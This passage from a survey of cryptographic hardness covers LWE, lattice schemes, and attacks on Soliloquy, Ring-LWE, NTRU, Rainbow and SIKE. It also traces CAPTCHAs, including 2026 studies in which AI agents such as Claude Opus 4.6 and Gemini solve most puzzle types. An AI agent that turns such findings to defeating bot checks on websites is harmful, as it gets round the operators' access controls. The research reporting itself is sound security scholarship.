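Regev's main theorem applies when αq is greater than 2√n. If an efficient program solves LWE, then an efficient quantum algorithm can estimate the length of the shortest vector in every n-dimensional lattice and find n short, linearly independent vectors, both to within a factor of roughly n/α. Regev (2009) explains in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* that only one step of the proof needs a quantum computer. In that step, an LWE solver makes it possible to find the lattice point nearest to a given target. An ordinary computer seems able to produce suitable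 targets only by starting from a lattice point and moving slightly away, so it already knows the answer. The solver is still useful to a quantum computer, which can use it to erase its record of the starting point.

Chris Peikert later removed the quantum step, but only for an enormous modulus or under a less standard assumption. In *Classical hardness of learning with errors*, Brakerski, Langlois and colleagues then gave a non-quantum proof for practical moduli, which grow only as a power of n.

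In Regev's cipher, the recipient publishes a list of such equations as the public key and keeps the secret numbers as the private key. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random selection of the equations and, if the bit is 1, adds about q/2 to the right-hand side. Adding the two equations above gives the coefficients 10, 12, 2 and 8 and the right-hand side 7. To send a 1, the sender adds 8 and transmits the combined equation with 15 on the right. The recipient puts the secret numbers into the left-hand side and gets 7. This differs from 15 by 8, which is about half of 17, so the bit was 1. A difference near 0 would have meant a 0.

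Like Merkle and Hellman's cipher, Regev's encrypts by adding up a selection from a public list, but its list doesn't need to hide an easy instance. The list consists of equations with random coefficients, and the secret affects only their right-hand sides. Regev proved that telling these right-hand sides from random numbers is as hard as finding the secret. The theorem therefore applies to the same distribution of keys that the generator produces, a result that knapsack ciphers lacked.

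The public key grows roughly as n^2, compared with n^4 for Ajtai-Dwork, and encryption expands each bit by a factor of about n instead of n^2. Encryption consists mostly of additions. Peikert, Vaikuntanathan and Waters soon reduced the expansion to a constant factor.

An attacker who can solve LWE for random secrets can solve it for any secret, because anyone can add a known random vector to the secret by adjusting the right-hand sides of the equations, much as one can shift the exponent in a discrete logarithm. LWE was also unusually flexible. Designers used it to build encryption that resists attackers who can request decryptions of other messages, encryption in which a person's email address serves as the public key, and fully homomorphic encryption, which lets an untrusted computer work on encrypted data without reading it.

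Unlike factoring and discrete logarithms, LWE had no known efficient quantum algorithm. In 2009 Regev acknowledged that the only evidence for the quantum hardness his theorem assumed was that no one had found a better quantum method. He also pointed out that an efficient attack on LWE would be a major discovery, because it would give a quantum algorithm that works on every lattice.

The main practical drawback was key size. A key contains at least n vectors of n numbers each, so designers soon tried to shrink it by generating many of the vectors from one, as NTRU had done.

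## CAPTCHAs and hard problems in AI, 2000 to 2026

The ciphers described so far rely on problems that are hard for both people and computers. From 2000, another group of researchers built security on tasks that were hard only for computers, such as reading a distorted word. A CAPTCHA is a test that a program can generate and grade, and that most people pass but current programs fail. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart".

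Websites had begun to need a test to tell people from programs. In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that voted thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. At Yahoo, programs were opening thousands of free email accounts a minute to send junk mail. Yahoo adopted a test designed at Carnegie Mellon, in which each new user had to type a distorted word.

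### Hardness by consensus

In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues tried to give these tests the same kind of foundation as ciphers. They noted that nobody can prove that every program will fail a test that people pass, because the human brain can itself be regarded as a program that passes it. They therefore followed cryptographers in assuming that some problem is hard and then proving that breaking the scheme would solve it.

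They define an AI problem as a set of instances, a probability distribution over them, and a function that gives the right answers. Some share of people must be able to solve it. The problem is hard if no current program correctly answers more than a stated share of random instances within a stated time, and the AI community agrees that such a program is difficult to find. A test is a CAPTCHA if any program that passes it often enough could be used to solve a hard AI problem.

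Because the distribution is part of the problem, this is a kind of average-case hardness that rests on expert opinion instead of a mathematical conjecture. Von Ahn and colleagues replied that cryptographers also depend on opinion when they assume nobody can factor a 1,024-bit number. They conceded that their assumption was more questionable than P ≠ NP, since many AI researchers expected all hard AI problems to be solved eventually. But they thought it might be safer than assuming that factoring is hard, since a quantum computer could make it easy.

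The definition also requires the test's code to be public, so an attacker knows everything except the random choices behind each puzzle. A test that draws its questions from a secret book does not qualify, because anyone who obtained the book could pass without advancing AI.

### What the reduction proves

One of the proposed tests, MATCHA, shows two images and asks whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. The underlying AI problem is to identify the original of a distorted image, given the full collection of originals. Someone with a program that passes MATCHA can compare the distorted image with every original in turn and pick at random among those that the program accepts. If the program's success rate is η and there are n originals, this finds the right one with a probability of at least

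η / (1 + 2n(1 − η)).

With 1,000 originals, the guarantee is about 33 percent for a program that passes 99.9 percent of the time, but 0.45 percent for one that passes 90 percent of the time, only a few times better than guessing. The reduction is valid, but it guarantees little for programs that can defeat a website without being nearly perfect.

Tests like Yahoo's need no such conversion, because the test is itself the AI problem of reading words from a particular list under a particular set of distortions. A program that passes has solved that problem, but it may be unable to read other words or other distortions. The theorem therefore holds even if a regularity in the generator's puzzles makes them much easier than reading distorted text in general. The AI community's judgement that distorted text is hard to read would then be about a different problem.

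CAPTCHAs have an advantage over ciphers because a person has to answer within a short time. A program written next year can't defeat a test that a site ran today, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for decades. But CAPTCHAs have no equivalent of a longer key. Von Ahn and colleagues suggested setting several puzzles instead. If people solve 90 percent of puzzles and the best program solves 10 percent, a site that requires three correct answers out of five will admit about 99 percent of people and less than 1 percent of programs. If the program improves to 87 percent, the same separation takes more than 2,000 puzzles. Once programs do better than people, repetition doesn't help.

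Von Ahn and colleagues called CAPTCHAs a "win-win situation" because either a CAPTCHA remains unbroken and separates people from computers, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. They hoped that security researchers, and even malicious programmers, would advance AI as codebreakers had advanced the study of factoring. Their argument omits the possibility that an attacker breaks the test by exploiting its generator, without solving a useful AI problem.

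### EZ-Gimpy and Gimpy

Yahoo's EZ-Gimpy test showed one distorted word on a cluttered background. A harder version, Gimpy, showed ten words overlapping in pairs, of which the user had to name three. The computer vision researchers Mori and Malik reported in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003) that their programs read the word in 176 of 191 EZ-Gimpy puzzles, or 92 percent. On Gimpy, the programs succeeded 33 percent of the time, though in only 24 trials.

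Mori and Malik used a general method for matching shapes. It describes each point on an outline by the positions of the other points around it, then looks for known shapes with similar descriptions. Malik and two other colleagues had already used this approach to recognise handwritten digits and three-dimensional objects. Mori and Malik wrote on their project page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, that the same basic ideas had also been used to find people in images.

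But the programs also used the generators' dictionaries, which contained only 561 words for EZ-Gimpy and 411 for Gimpy. A random guess at an EZ-Gimpy word would be right about once in 561 attempts. In Gimpy, the overlapping words often made single letters unreadable, even to a person. The program concentrated on the first or last two letters of each word, which were usually the clearest and matched few words in so short a dictionary. The source code, which must by definition be public for a CAPTCHA, also let the researchers generate as many practice images as they wanted.

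The result was therefore partly an advance in object recognition and partly a consequence of short word lists, and the experiments do not separate the two. Von Ahn and colleagues welcomed an early version of the work as encouraging progress, but noted that nobody had proved that a program that passes Yahoo's test can read text under other distortions.

### Constant pixel counts and fixed lengths

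Later designers dropped the dictionaries and used random strings of characters. By then, researchers knew that neural networks could recognise a single distorted character at least 95 percent of the time when given its location. Finding where each character begins and ends, called segmentation, was much harder, and designers based their schemes on it.

Microsoft had used a CAPTCHA since 2002 to protect Hotmail and other services. It hid eight characters among random arcs that a program might mistake for parts of letters. Specialists in document processing, machine learning and security had refined it over several years, aiming to limit programs to one success in 10,000 attempts. In 2008 Yan and El Ahmad reported in *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* that a simple program correctly separated all eight characters in 92 percent of 500 new puzzles, taking less than a tenth of a second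 for each. They did not run the next step, recognizing the characters, but estimated an overall success rate of 0.92 × 0.95^8, or 61 percent, by assuming that a neural network would read each character correctly 95 percent of the time.

The researchers had no access to the source code, but they found the regularities by studying 100 sample puzzles. Every puzzle had exactly eight characters, so they could program the attack to look for eight pieces. The thick arcs usually covered fewer pixels than a letter and lay closer to the edge of the image, and they never formed closed loops like those in A, B or 8. Where characters touched, dividing the joined piece into equal parts often separated them.

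Segmentation in general remained difficult. On Google's scheme, which crowded the letters together and varied their number, the same program separated the letters in only 12 of 100 puzzles, for an estimated overall success rate of 8.7 percent. A modified version had an estimated success rate of about 60 percent on a Yahoo scheme. Yan and El Ahmad therefore did not claim to have overturned the principle of relying on segmentation, but all three companies had implemented it with flaws that a program could exploit.

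An earlier attack by Yan and El Ahmad used an even simpler regularity, the number of pixels in each character. Captchaservice.org, a website that generated puzzles for others, offered several schemes that defeated the best commercial text recognition software. Yan and El Ahmad solved almost all of these puzzles by separating the characters and counting the pixels in each. The distortions changed a letter's shape, but its pixel count still identified it. Because the attack only counted pixels, it contributed nothing to text recognition.

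### Fifteen schemes in 2011

Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, tested a single tool on 15 schemes from popular websites and broke 13 of them. Each test used 1,000 puzzles that had played no part in developing the tool. It broke seven of the schemes without any new algorithm. For five of the 15, they could also compare the tool with people:

| Scheme | Tool's success | People's success | Weakness |
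|---|---|---|---|
| Blizzard | 70% | 89–95% | Limited set of text colours |
| Authorize | 66% | 95–98% | Background noise that a filter could remove |
| eBay | 43% | 93% | Always six digits, of similar width |
| Baidu | 5% | 90–93% | Always four characters |
| reCAPTCHA | 0% | 72–75% | None found |

The tool's rates cover only the puzzles it answered, and it skipped between 2 and 25 percent of the puzzles from the four schemes it broke. The figures for people are optimistic estimates, because nobody outside the companies knew the correct answers.

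Nearly every failure came from the generator. The news site Slashdot used English words as its puzzles, so a spelling checker helped raise the tool's success rate there from 24 to 35 percent. Only Google's scheme and reCAPTCHA, which Google also ran, withstood the tool. Bursztein and colleagues attributed the resistance of Google's scheme to letters that ran together in strings of unpredictable length and width.

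Other ways of making the puzzles harder hindered people more than programs. People correctly read 98 percent of puzzles made of digits, but only 82 percent of those that mixed digits with capital and small letters. The larger alphabet barely slowed the tool. The one scheme in the table that resisted attack was also the one people failed most often, about a quarter of the time.

Researchers have never agreed on when a CAPTCHA counts as broken. Microsoft's limit was a 0.01 percent success rate for automated attacks, but Bursztein and colleagues considered that too ambitious, because random guesses can succeed, and set theirs at 1 percent. At that rate, a program that makes 10,000 attempts to open an email account gets about 100 accounts. A program needs a much higher rate to buy up concert tickets before the public does. In cryptography, a method that broke 1 percent of keys would be a disaster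 for any scheme.

### A network built for house numbers

Two years later, Google's own researchers broke the text in reCAPTCHA. They wanted to read house numbers in Street View photographs so that Google Maps could place buildings correctly. Earlier systems found the number, then separated the digits, then recognised each one. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes one neural network trained to do all three at once, directly from the pixels. It read 96 percent of the complete numbers in a public collection of photographs, and the system eventually transcribed nearly 100 million numbers worldwide.

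Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a similar network on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA puzzles. It correctly transcribed 99.8 percent of 100,000 test images. The network did not depend on a fixed text length or a dictionary, and it did not need a separate step to split the text into characters. They concluded that the number of layers was crucial, since wider networks with fewer layers did worse on house numbers.

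This is the clearest case of a general advance among the results on distorted text. The same design handled both artificial distortions and photographs from more than a dozen countries, with their shadows, odd angles and varied lettering. But the network that read reCAPTCHA was trained on millions of reCAPTCHA images, and few outsiders could have collected as many with the correct answers. It also assumed that no word had more than eight characters. The experiment showed that people no longer had an advantage in reading this kind of text, but a network trained only on house numbers would not have passed the test.

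### Replayed puzzles and paid solvers

Some CAPTCHAs failed for reasons unrelated to AI or to how the puzzles looked. *The AI Hardness of CAPTCHAs does not imply Robust Network Security* (Caine and Hengartner, 2007) examined the ticket agency tickets.com, where the sales server chose each answer, a seven-digit number, and a separate server drew it. The drawing server kept no record of earlier requests, so anyone who repeated a request received a new picture of the same number, with a different font and background.

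This greatly helped a weak reading program, which identified an average of 5.4 of the seven digits from one picture. Its mistakes differed from picture to picture, so taking the most common reading of each digit across several pictures corrected them. In 40 simulated attacks on stored images, the program found the right number every time, using an average of 7.2 pictures and about ten seconds. Customers had 60 seconds to answer. YouTube had a similar fault for the first few minutes after its registration page loaded.

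Von Ahn and colleagues had relied on repetition to strengthen a CAPTCHA, but with new random choices each time. Repetition helps the attacker when the answer stays the same. The remedy was for the puzzle server to choose a new answer for every picture, with no change to the puzzles themselves. Caine and Hengartner concluded that a good CAPTCHA must be hard for AI, but that this is not enough.

An attacker can also hire people. A CAPTCHA at best establishes that a human answered the puzzle, and that person need not be the one who uses the account. Bursztein and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label 11,000 puzzles from each of the 15 schemes they studied. Their figures for human accuracy came partly from an underground solving service. Caine and Hengartner also mention a free pornography site whose visitors had to solve puzzles that the operator had copied from elsewhere.

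It can be hard for an observer to tell whether a program or a person is solving a CAPTCHA. In February 2008 a security firm analysed a program that was opening Windows Live email accounts. The program sent each puzzle to a remote server for an answer and passed 30 to 35 percent of them. Yan and El Ahmad, who had an automated attack on the same scheme, could not say whether the server's answers came from software or cheap labour.

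### Images, logic puzzles and AI agents

After distorted text, websites asked users to select photographs, such as every picture of a cat. Later tests added spatial reasoning, such as rotating an object or matching icons. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces how programs came to defeat each type. It cites attacks on image tests from 2016, 2020 and 2024, and concludes that recognising objects in a still picture no longer provides reliable protection.

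Logic puzzles lasted until general-purpose AI models could interpret images and operate a web browser. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved every instance of a puzzle that asks the user to select an animal. On Bingo, where the user completes a line in a grid by swapping two cells, models succeeded 80 to 90 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues trace this to the form of the puzzles. Once a model has read the grid correctly, it has only a few swaps to check and two clicks to make.

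The structure of Bingo helped the models, but they were not built to solve CAPTCHAs, and the same abilities let them do office work in a browser. Their success is therefore a more general advance than that of the 2013 reCAPTCHA network, which had to learn from examples of the test.

Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models on ten types of puzzle in a simulated browser:

| Model | Average success |
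|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.2% |
| GLM-5V | 16.2% |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4% |

Four of the models read every distorted text. Clicking a series of icons in the right order was the hardest task for most of them, and even Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only 55.5 percent of the time. Scores were lower on pages cluttered with irrelevant content, and lower still when the test also checked whether the clicks and drags were consistent with a genuine solution.

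Song and colleagues describe current agents as brittle, which is reasonable for someone deciding whether to let an agent run errands online. The same scores would worry a website owner. By the 1 percent standard of 2011, Claude Opus 4.6 broke all ten CAPTCHA types on uncluttered pages, and even Qwen-Max, which scored zero on six types, broke the other four. Liu and colleagues argue for a stricter standard, under which a defence must keep programs' success rates near zero, because a single success may be enough to reach sensitive data.

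They responded with 27 new types of puzzle, which require the user to follow movement, remember what appeared earlier or drag objects precisely. A program generates nearly all the puzzles and their answers. In tests, people quickly solved almost all of the puzzles, while leading models solved fewer than one in ten.

That gap is partly due to how the puzzles were chosen. Liu and colleagues tested candidate puzzle types on a model and on people, and kept those that people passed and the model failed. The low scores therefore show that such puzzles existed in early 2026, but not that models were far from having the abilities needed to solve them. Some failures also seem shallow. In one jigsaw puzzle, the agent looked at the right part of the page but pressed submit at its sixth step without dragging a piece. More reasoning did not help, though better mouse control might. Neither study covers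 models released since mid-2026.

### How much AI research gained

Von Ahn and colleagues were right that people would eventually write programs that could read distorted text, and that this ability would be useful. There is less evidence that CAPTCHAs led to these programs. In three cases, researchers developed a method for another purpose and then tried it on a CAPTCHA. The shape-matching method used on EZ-Gimpy came from work on handwriting and three-dimensional objects, the network that read reCAPTCHA came from work on maps, and the models that solve Bingo are general products.

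The tests did serve as benchmarks. Mori and Malik valued them because the clutter was designed to confuse programs and the supply of images was practically unlimited, which was rare in object recognition at the time. The attacks of 2008 and 2011 mostly produced useful advice for website owners on designing better CAPTCHAs, such as varying the number of characters, rather than the solutions to hard AI problems expected under the win-win argument.

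The argument is also flawed because a benefit to science does not compensate the websites that lose their protection. When the Microsoft scheme failed, computer vision gained little and Hotmail had to deal with the junk mail. After a real advance such as the 2013 network, websites that relied on distorted text still needed another way to keep programs out.

### Behaviour and credentials

Google had begun to make that change before it published the 99.8 percent result. In 2013 it introduced a system that assessed a user's behaviour before, during and after the test. Goodfellow and colleagues said that their result did not make reCAPTCHA less effective overall, because the distorted text increasingly served to give users something to interact with while the system monitored them. *Are you a robot?* (Shet, December 2014) announced that many users would only have to tick a box, while those whose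 behaviour was inconclusive would still get a puzzle. In the preceding week, more than 60 percent of WordPress's reCAPTCHA traffic and more than 80 percent of the games shop Humble Bundle's had passed without a puzzle.

Other services have made similar changes. Song and colleagues describe sites that show a CAPTCHA only when traffic looks automated, and tests that examine how a user clicks and drags as well as the final answer. The researchers added their own checks on the solving process, which lowered the models' scores, but did not try to reproduce the full detection systems that companies use.

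Behavioural checks lack most of what the 2003 definition required. Google did not publish how its system weighs a user's behaviour, so the AI community has no stated problem to judge. No reduction shows that a program which passes must have solved any other problem. The protection depends partly on attackers not knowing what the system measures, much like the secret book that von Ahn and colleagues excluded.

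Another approach replaces the test with a certificate. A 2005 report for the World Wide Web Consortium suggested issuing digital keys to trusted users, partly because blind people cannot solve visual puzzles. Caine and Hengartner objected that someone could obtain a key and give it to a program, and the site could not then tell the program from the person. The same objection applies to more recent proposals for personhood credentials, which an issuer would give to each person only once. That limit would restrict how many accounts a single buyer or thief could open, but it would not reveal who or what was using them. Personhood credentials depend on the issuer's identity checks and on digital signatures, rather than on a gap between human and machine ability. The signatures in turn depend on mathematical problems and key generators of the kind that CAPTCHAs had avoided.

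## Schemes given extra structure to save space, 2009 to 2026

A cipher based on learning with errors (LWE) needs a separate list of random coefficients for every equation in its key. With 512 secret numbers, a key contains at least 512 equations of 512 coefficients each, or 262,144 numbers. From 2009, designers shrank these keys by deriving many equations from one list. These equations are related, and an attacker can look for a way to use the relations.

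### Rings and modules

A list of four numbers, such as 14, 15, 5, 2, can supply all the coefficients for four equations in four unknowns. In the table below, each row after the first is the row above with its last number moved to the front and its sign changed. Each column gives the coefficients of one equation, so the first equation has the left-hand side 14s₁ − 2s₂ − 5s₃ − 15s₄.

| Unknown | Equation 1 | Equation 2 | Equation 3 | Equation 4 |
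|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 14 | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| s₂ | −2 | 14 | 15 | 5 |
| s₃ | −5 | −2 | 14 | 15 |
| s₄ | −15 | −5 | −2 | 14 |

Multiplying polynomials produces the same table. If x⁴ counts as −1, then multiplying 14 + 15x + 5x² + 2x³ by x gives −2 + 14x + 15x² + 5x³, which is the second row. Polynomials with such a rule form a ring, a system in which one can add, subtract and multiply.

Ring-LWE is LWE with polynomials in place of single numbers. Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev (2013), in *On Ideal Lattices and Learning with Errors Over Rings*, use polynomials with n coefficients modulo q, where n is a power of 2 and xⁿ counts as −1. The secret is a polynomial s. Each sample is a pair of polynomials. The first, a, is random, and the second is a × s plus an error polynomial with small random coefficients. The problem is to tell such samples from pairs of random polynomials. One sample gives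 n equations, where LWE would need n samples, so the key shrinks by a factor of n. When n is 512, 512 coefficients replace 262,144 numbers.

Ring-LWE also has a narrower guarantee than LWE. Regev's theorem shows that LWE is at least as hard as certain problems in every lattice. The theorem for Ring-LWE covers only ideal lattices, which for this ring are lattices that contain the shifted, sign-changed copy of each of their vectors. This symmetry was already known to let anyone estimate the length of the shortest vector, although nobody knew how to use that to find the vector. Lyubashevsky and colleagues reported that the best algorithms did essentially no better on ideal lattices than on general ones, but thought it was probably too early to be very confident. *Efficient Public Key Encryption Based on Ideal Lattices* (Stehlé, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2009) had already described encryption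 with a similar guarantee and keys whose length grows almost in proportion to n.

Module-LWE lies between LWE and Ring-LWE. It uses a small grid of polynomials, each with its own random coefficients. A two-by-two grid of polynomials with 256 coefficients each handles 512 secret numbers using 1,024 random coefficients. A grid of one polynomial gives Ring-LWE, and a grid of single numbers gives LWE. *Worst-case to average-case reductions for module lattices*, by Adeline Langlois and Damien Stehlé, presents Module-LWE as a bridge between the two. Module-LWE underlies ML-KEM, formerly Kyber, an American encryption standard. In 2021 Kyber's designers listed an open question: whether attackers could reduce module lattices faster than unstructured ones. Engelberts and de Perthuis have since analysed the average case at practical sizes. They say earlier work had established only worst-case growth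 rates.

### Soliloquy and short generators

A designer can make keys still smaller by publishing an ideal lattice made up of all the multiples of one short polynomial, called a generator, and keeping that polynomial as the private key. Soliloquy, a cipher from the British government's cryptographers at CESG, worked this way. According to The Register (2014), it dated from 2007 and had public keys of 3,000 to 10,000 bits. Peter Campbell, Michael Groves and Dan Shepherd developed a quantum attack on it between 2010 and 2013, and CESG abandoned the design and published an account of the work in 2014.

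The attack first finds any generator, however long, and then shortens it. Numbers of the form a + b√2, where a and b are integers, illustrate the second step. Suppose the private key is 5 + √2. The number 45 + 32√2 has the same multiples, because it equals (5 + √2) × (1 + √2)³ and 1 + √2 is a unit. This means its reciprocal, −1 + √2, also has the form a + b√2.

An attacker who has only the long generator can measure how lopsided it is by comparing its values with √2 replaced by 1.414 and by −1.414. These are about 90.25 and −0.25, so the ratio of their sizes is about 354. Each division by 1 + √2 divides this ratio by about 5.83. Three divisions bring it as close to 1 as possible and give 5 + √2.

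Soliloquy's ring had many independent units instead of one, so the attacker had to choose the right combination. The logarithms of the units form a lattice, and choosing the combination means finding a nearby lattice point. That is hard in general, but number theorists already knew a nearly orthogonal basis for this lattice, so simple rounding works. Ronald Cramer, Léo Ducas, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev proved this in 2016 for a large class of the rings that cryptographers use. The shortening step runs on an ordinary computer, and only the search for a first generator needs a quantum computer to run in polynomial time. The same approach applies to Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren's 2010 homomorphic encryption scheme, whose keys also had short generators.

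Most ideal lattices have no such generator, and Ring-LWE keys do not include one, so the attack broke neither the general short-vector problem nor Ring-LWE. But it soon led to a quantum algorithm, by Cramer, Ducas and Benjamin Wesolowski, that finds moderately short vectors in all ideal lattices, though not short enough to break Ring-LWE. Stehlé (2021), in *Intractability assumptions on module lattices*, noted that the ideal-lattice problem now seemed easier than anyone knew when Ring-LWE appeared, and that the worst-case theorem does not help designers choose parameters. A quantum algorithm for module lattices followed in November 2026.

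### Ring-LWE with the wrong errors

A Ring-LWE designer chooses the ring, the modulus and the size of the errors. In 2015 Yara Elias, Kristin Lauter, Ekin Ozman and Katherine Stange published examples of choices that make the problem easy.

Suppose x⁴ counts as −100 instead of −1, and the modulus is 101. Since −100 and 1 are equal modulo 101, x = 1 satisfies this rule, and an attacker can substitute it. Every polynomial then becomes a single number, the sum of its coefficients. If each of the four errors is −1, 0 or 1, their sum lies between −4 and 4. The attacker tries all 101 possible values for the sum of the secret coefficients and rejects any that would need a larger error. Each sample eliminates about ten out of eleven wrong values, so after five samples only the right one is likely to remain. If the samples were random, probably no value would remain, so the attacker can tell real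 samples from random ones.

Setting x = 1 fails when xⁿ counts as −1, because 1 would then have to equal −1, which is false for every odd modulus above 1. Other values of x may satisfy the rule, but they multiply the errors by different powers of x and can spread them over the whole range. In *Security considerations for Galois (non-dual) RLWE families*, Chen, Lauter and Stange (2016) found an infinite family of vulnerable cases with narrow errors and showed that their attack cannot work in the power-of-two rings that most designers use.

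Chris Peikert replied in *How (Not) to Instantiate Ring-LWE* (2016) that nobody had proposed the weak cases for use and that their discoverers had been looking for insecure ones. All of them had errors much narrower than the hardness theorem requires. In the 2015 cases, the errors barely varied in most directions, so each sample revealed many error-free equations, which ordinary elimination could solve. Peikert also proved that any choice satisfying the theorem's conditions resists broad generalisations of these attacks, so the same rings are safe from them if the errors are wide enough.

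Cryptographers disagreed about how much reassurance the theorem gave. A contributor to the discussion thread *ideal-svp attacks?* objected that such theorems assume large errors and lose so much in the reduction that they imply nothing about the security of any real cryptosystem. A designer who picks practical sizes may therefore be outside the proven range without being in a class known to be weak. Bernstein (2016), in *more Ring-LWE attacks*, reported that the cryptographer Steven Galbraith doubted whether such systems were ready for standardisation. Bernstein asked representatives of NIST, the American standards institute, what they thought, and they replied that it was important to read the papers. Bernstein agreed, but wrote that the real question was how anyone would turn them into risk assessments.

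### NTRU with an overlarge modulus

An NTRU public key is the quotient of two secret polynomials with small coefficients, reduced modulo q. In the original cipher, q had about 6 to 8 bits. Designers of homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data, needed a much larger q because each multiplication enlarges the errors. They chose moduli of hundreds of bits but kept the secret polynomials small.

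In 2016 Martin Albrecht, Shi Bai and Léo Ducas showed that such "overstretched" keys are much weaker than their dimension suggests. Their attack uses another symmetry of the ring, which replaces x with −x. Multiplying a polynomial by its reflected version leaves only even powers of x. With x⁴ = −1, for example,

(1 + x + x² − x³) × (1 − x + x² + x³) = −2 + 2x².

Four coefficients have become two, and their size has grown from 1 to 2. An attacker can do the same to the public key without knowing the secret polynomials, because the quotient of two products is the product of the quotients. The resulting lattice has half the dimension, but the secret vector in it is longer. For an ordinary modulus, the extra length cancels the benefit of the smaller dimension, but if the modulus is enormous, the vector is still tiny by comparison and the attack becomes easier.

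Paul Kirchner and Pierre-Alain Fouque found in 2017 that the attack did not need the reflection, the extra symmetry that had first revealed the weakness. The weakness came from the size of the modulus q. In a ring, every shifted copy of a short secret vector is also a short vector in the lattice. When q is large, these copies fill an unusually dense sublattice, which lattice reduction finds sooner than the standard estimates predict. NTRU with its usual modulus was unaffected, as was Ring-LWE, which designers of homomorphic encryption adopted instead.

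### Sparse secrets

Homomorphic encryption libraries also made the secret smaller. If all its coefficients are −1, 0 or 1, errors grow more slowly during a computation. Some designers also made the secret sparse, with nearly all its coefficients equal to 0. IBM's library HElib used secrets with only 64 nonzero coefficients.

With 1,024 coefficients, there are about 2^405 such secrets, far too many to try them all. But an attacker can pick 100 positions at random and assume that they all contain 0. The guess is right about once in 900 attempts, and each attempt requires solving an LWE problem with 100 fewer unknowns. The computation needed for lattice reduction grows exponentially with the dimension, so 900 of these smaller attacks can take less computation than one full attack.

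In 2017 Albrecht combined this kind of guessing with improved lattice attacks and applied them to settings from two libraries, HElib and Microsoft's SEAL. Both were supposed to provide 80 bits of security with a dimension of 1,024 and a modulus of about 47 bits. He estimated 68 bits for SEAL 2.0 and 62 bits for HElib, where the 2^62 operations would take less than two months at a trillion operations a second.

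A consortium of companies and academics responded with the Homomorphic Encryption Standard of November 2018, which gives the largest safe modulus for each dimension. At dimension 1,024, with secret coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, the modulus can be at most 27 bits for 128-bit security. The standard leaves out sparse secrets. Small secrets that are not sparse have better theoretical support. In *On the Hardness of Module Learning with Errors with Short Distributions*, Boudgoust, Jeudy and colleagues (2023) proved that Module-LWE stays hard with bounded secrets and errors under specific conditions on the parameters. LWE with sufficiently wide errors and secrets drawn from the full range was never in question.

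### Rainbow's second layer

Designers outside lattice cryptography also added structure to save space. In the signature scheme Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV), the public key is a list of quadratic equations in many unknowns. The message determines their right-hand sides, and a signature is a solution to the equations. The trapdoor is a secret change of variables that splits the unknowns into two groups, "oil" and "vinegar", so that no equation multiplies two oil unknowns together. The signer picks random values for the vinegar unknowns, which leaves linear equations in the oil unknowns. For example, if x is vinegar and y is oil in the equation xy + 3y + x² = 20, choosing x = 2 leaves 5y = 16, which is easy to solve in the finite field the scheme uses.

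UOV needs many vinegar unknowns to be secure, which makes its keys large. Rainbow, which Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt published in 2005, needs fewer because it adds a second layer of equations. The signer solves the first layer and uses the results as vinegar for the second. NIST chose Rainbow as one of three signature finalists in its first competition for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers.

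The layers gave Rainbow's hidden solutions an additional pattern. Ward Beullens showed in February 2022 that an attacker can choose a random direction and derive linear equations from the public key. About once in 16 attempts at the smallest size, one of the hidden vectors satisfies them all. The equations then remove about two thirds of the unknowns, and a standard solver can find the rest. In Beullens's tests, recovering a key for the smallest parameters in Rainbow's second-round submission took an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

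The attack did not provide a fast way to solve general quadratic equations, an NP-hard problem, or break UOV without layers. UOV, which had Beullens among its submitters, was still a candidate in NIST's additional signature competition in 2026, according to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*.

### SIKE's published points

SIKE let two people agree on a secret key using elliptic curves, which are curves whose points can be added together. An isogeny is a map from one such curve to another that preserves this addition, and the isogeny problem is to find such a map given only the two curves. SIKE had very small keys, about 330 bytes at the smallest size, but the structure that made it breakable was there to make the exchange work, not to save space.

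Each person starts from the same public curve and follows a secret isogeny to a new curve. To reach a shared result, each must repeat their isogeny from the other's new curve. A set of points on the starting curve defines the isogeny, so each person needs to know where the other's map sends those points. In SIKE, each person therefore published the images of two points along with their new curve, and anyone could use these to compute the images of a whole group of points.

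An isogeny of a known size is determined by its values at enough points, much as a straight line is determined by two points. SIKE's published points always gave more than enough values, so public information determined the secret from the start, and its safety depended on nobody knowing how to compute it. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found a way, using a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Their program recovered a key at the smallest proposed size in about 62 minutes on a single processor core, and at the largest in less than 21 hours.

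The first version of the attack also used special properties of SIKE's starting curve, but Damien Robert soon removed that condition. The attack still needs the extra points, so the general isogeny problem, which does not supply them, is as hard as before. SQIsign, a signature scheme that relies on a form of that problem and publishes no such points, was also in the third round of NIST's competition in 2026. It uses Kani's theorem to make signatures faster.

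### HAWK's reflection

Léo Ducas and three colleagues introduced the signature scheme HAWK in 2022. It starts from the simplest lattice, the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates, and hides the directions of its axes. The public key gives the lengths of a set of basis vectors and the angles between them, but not the vectors themselves.

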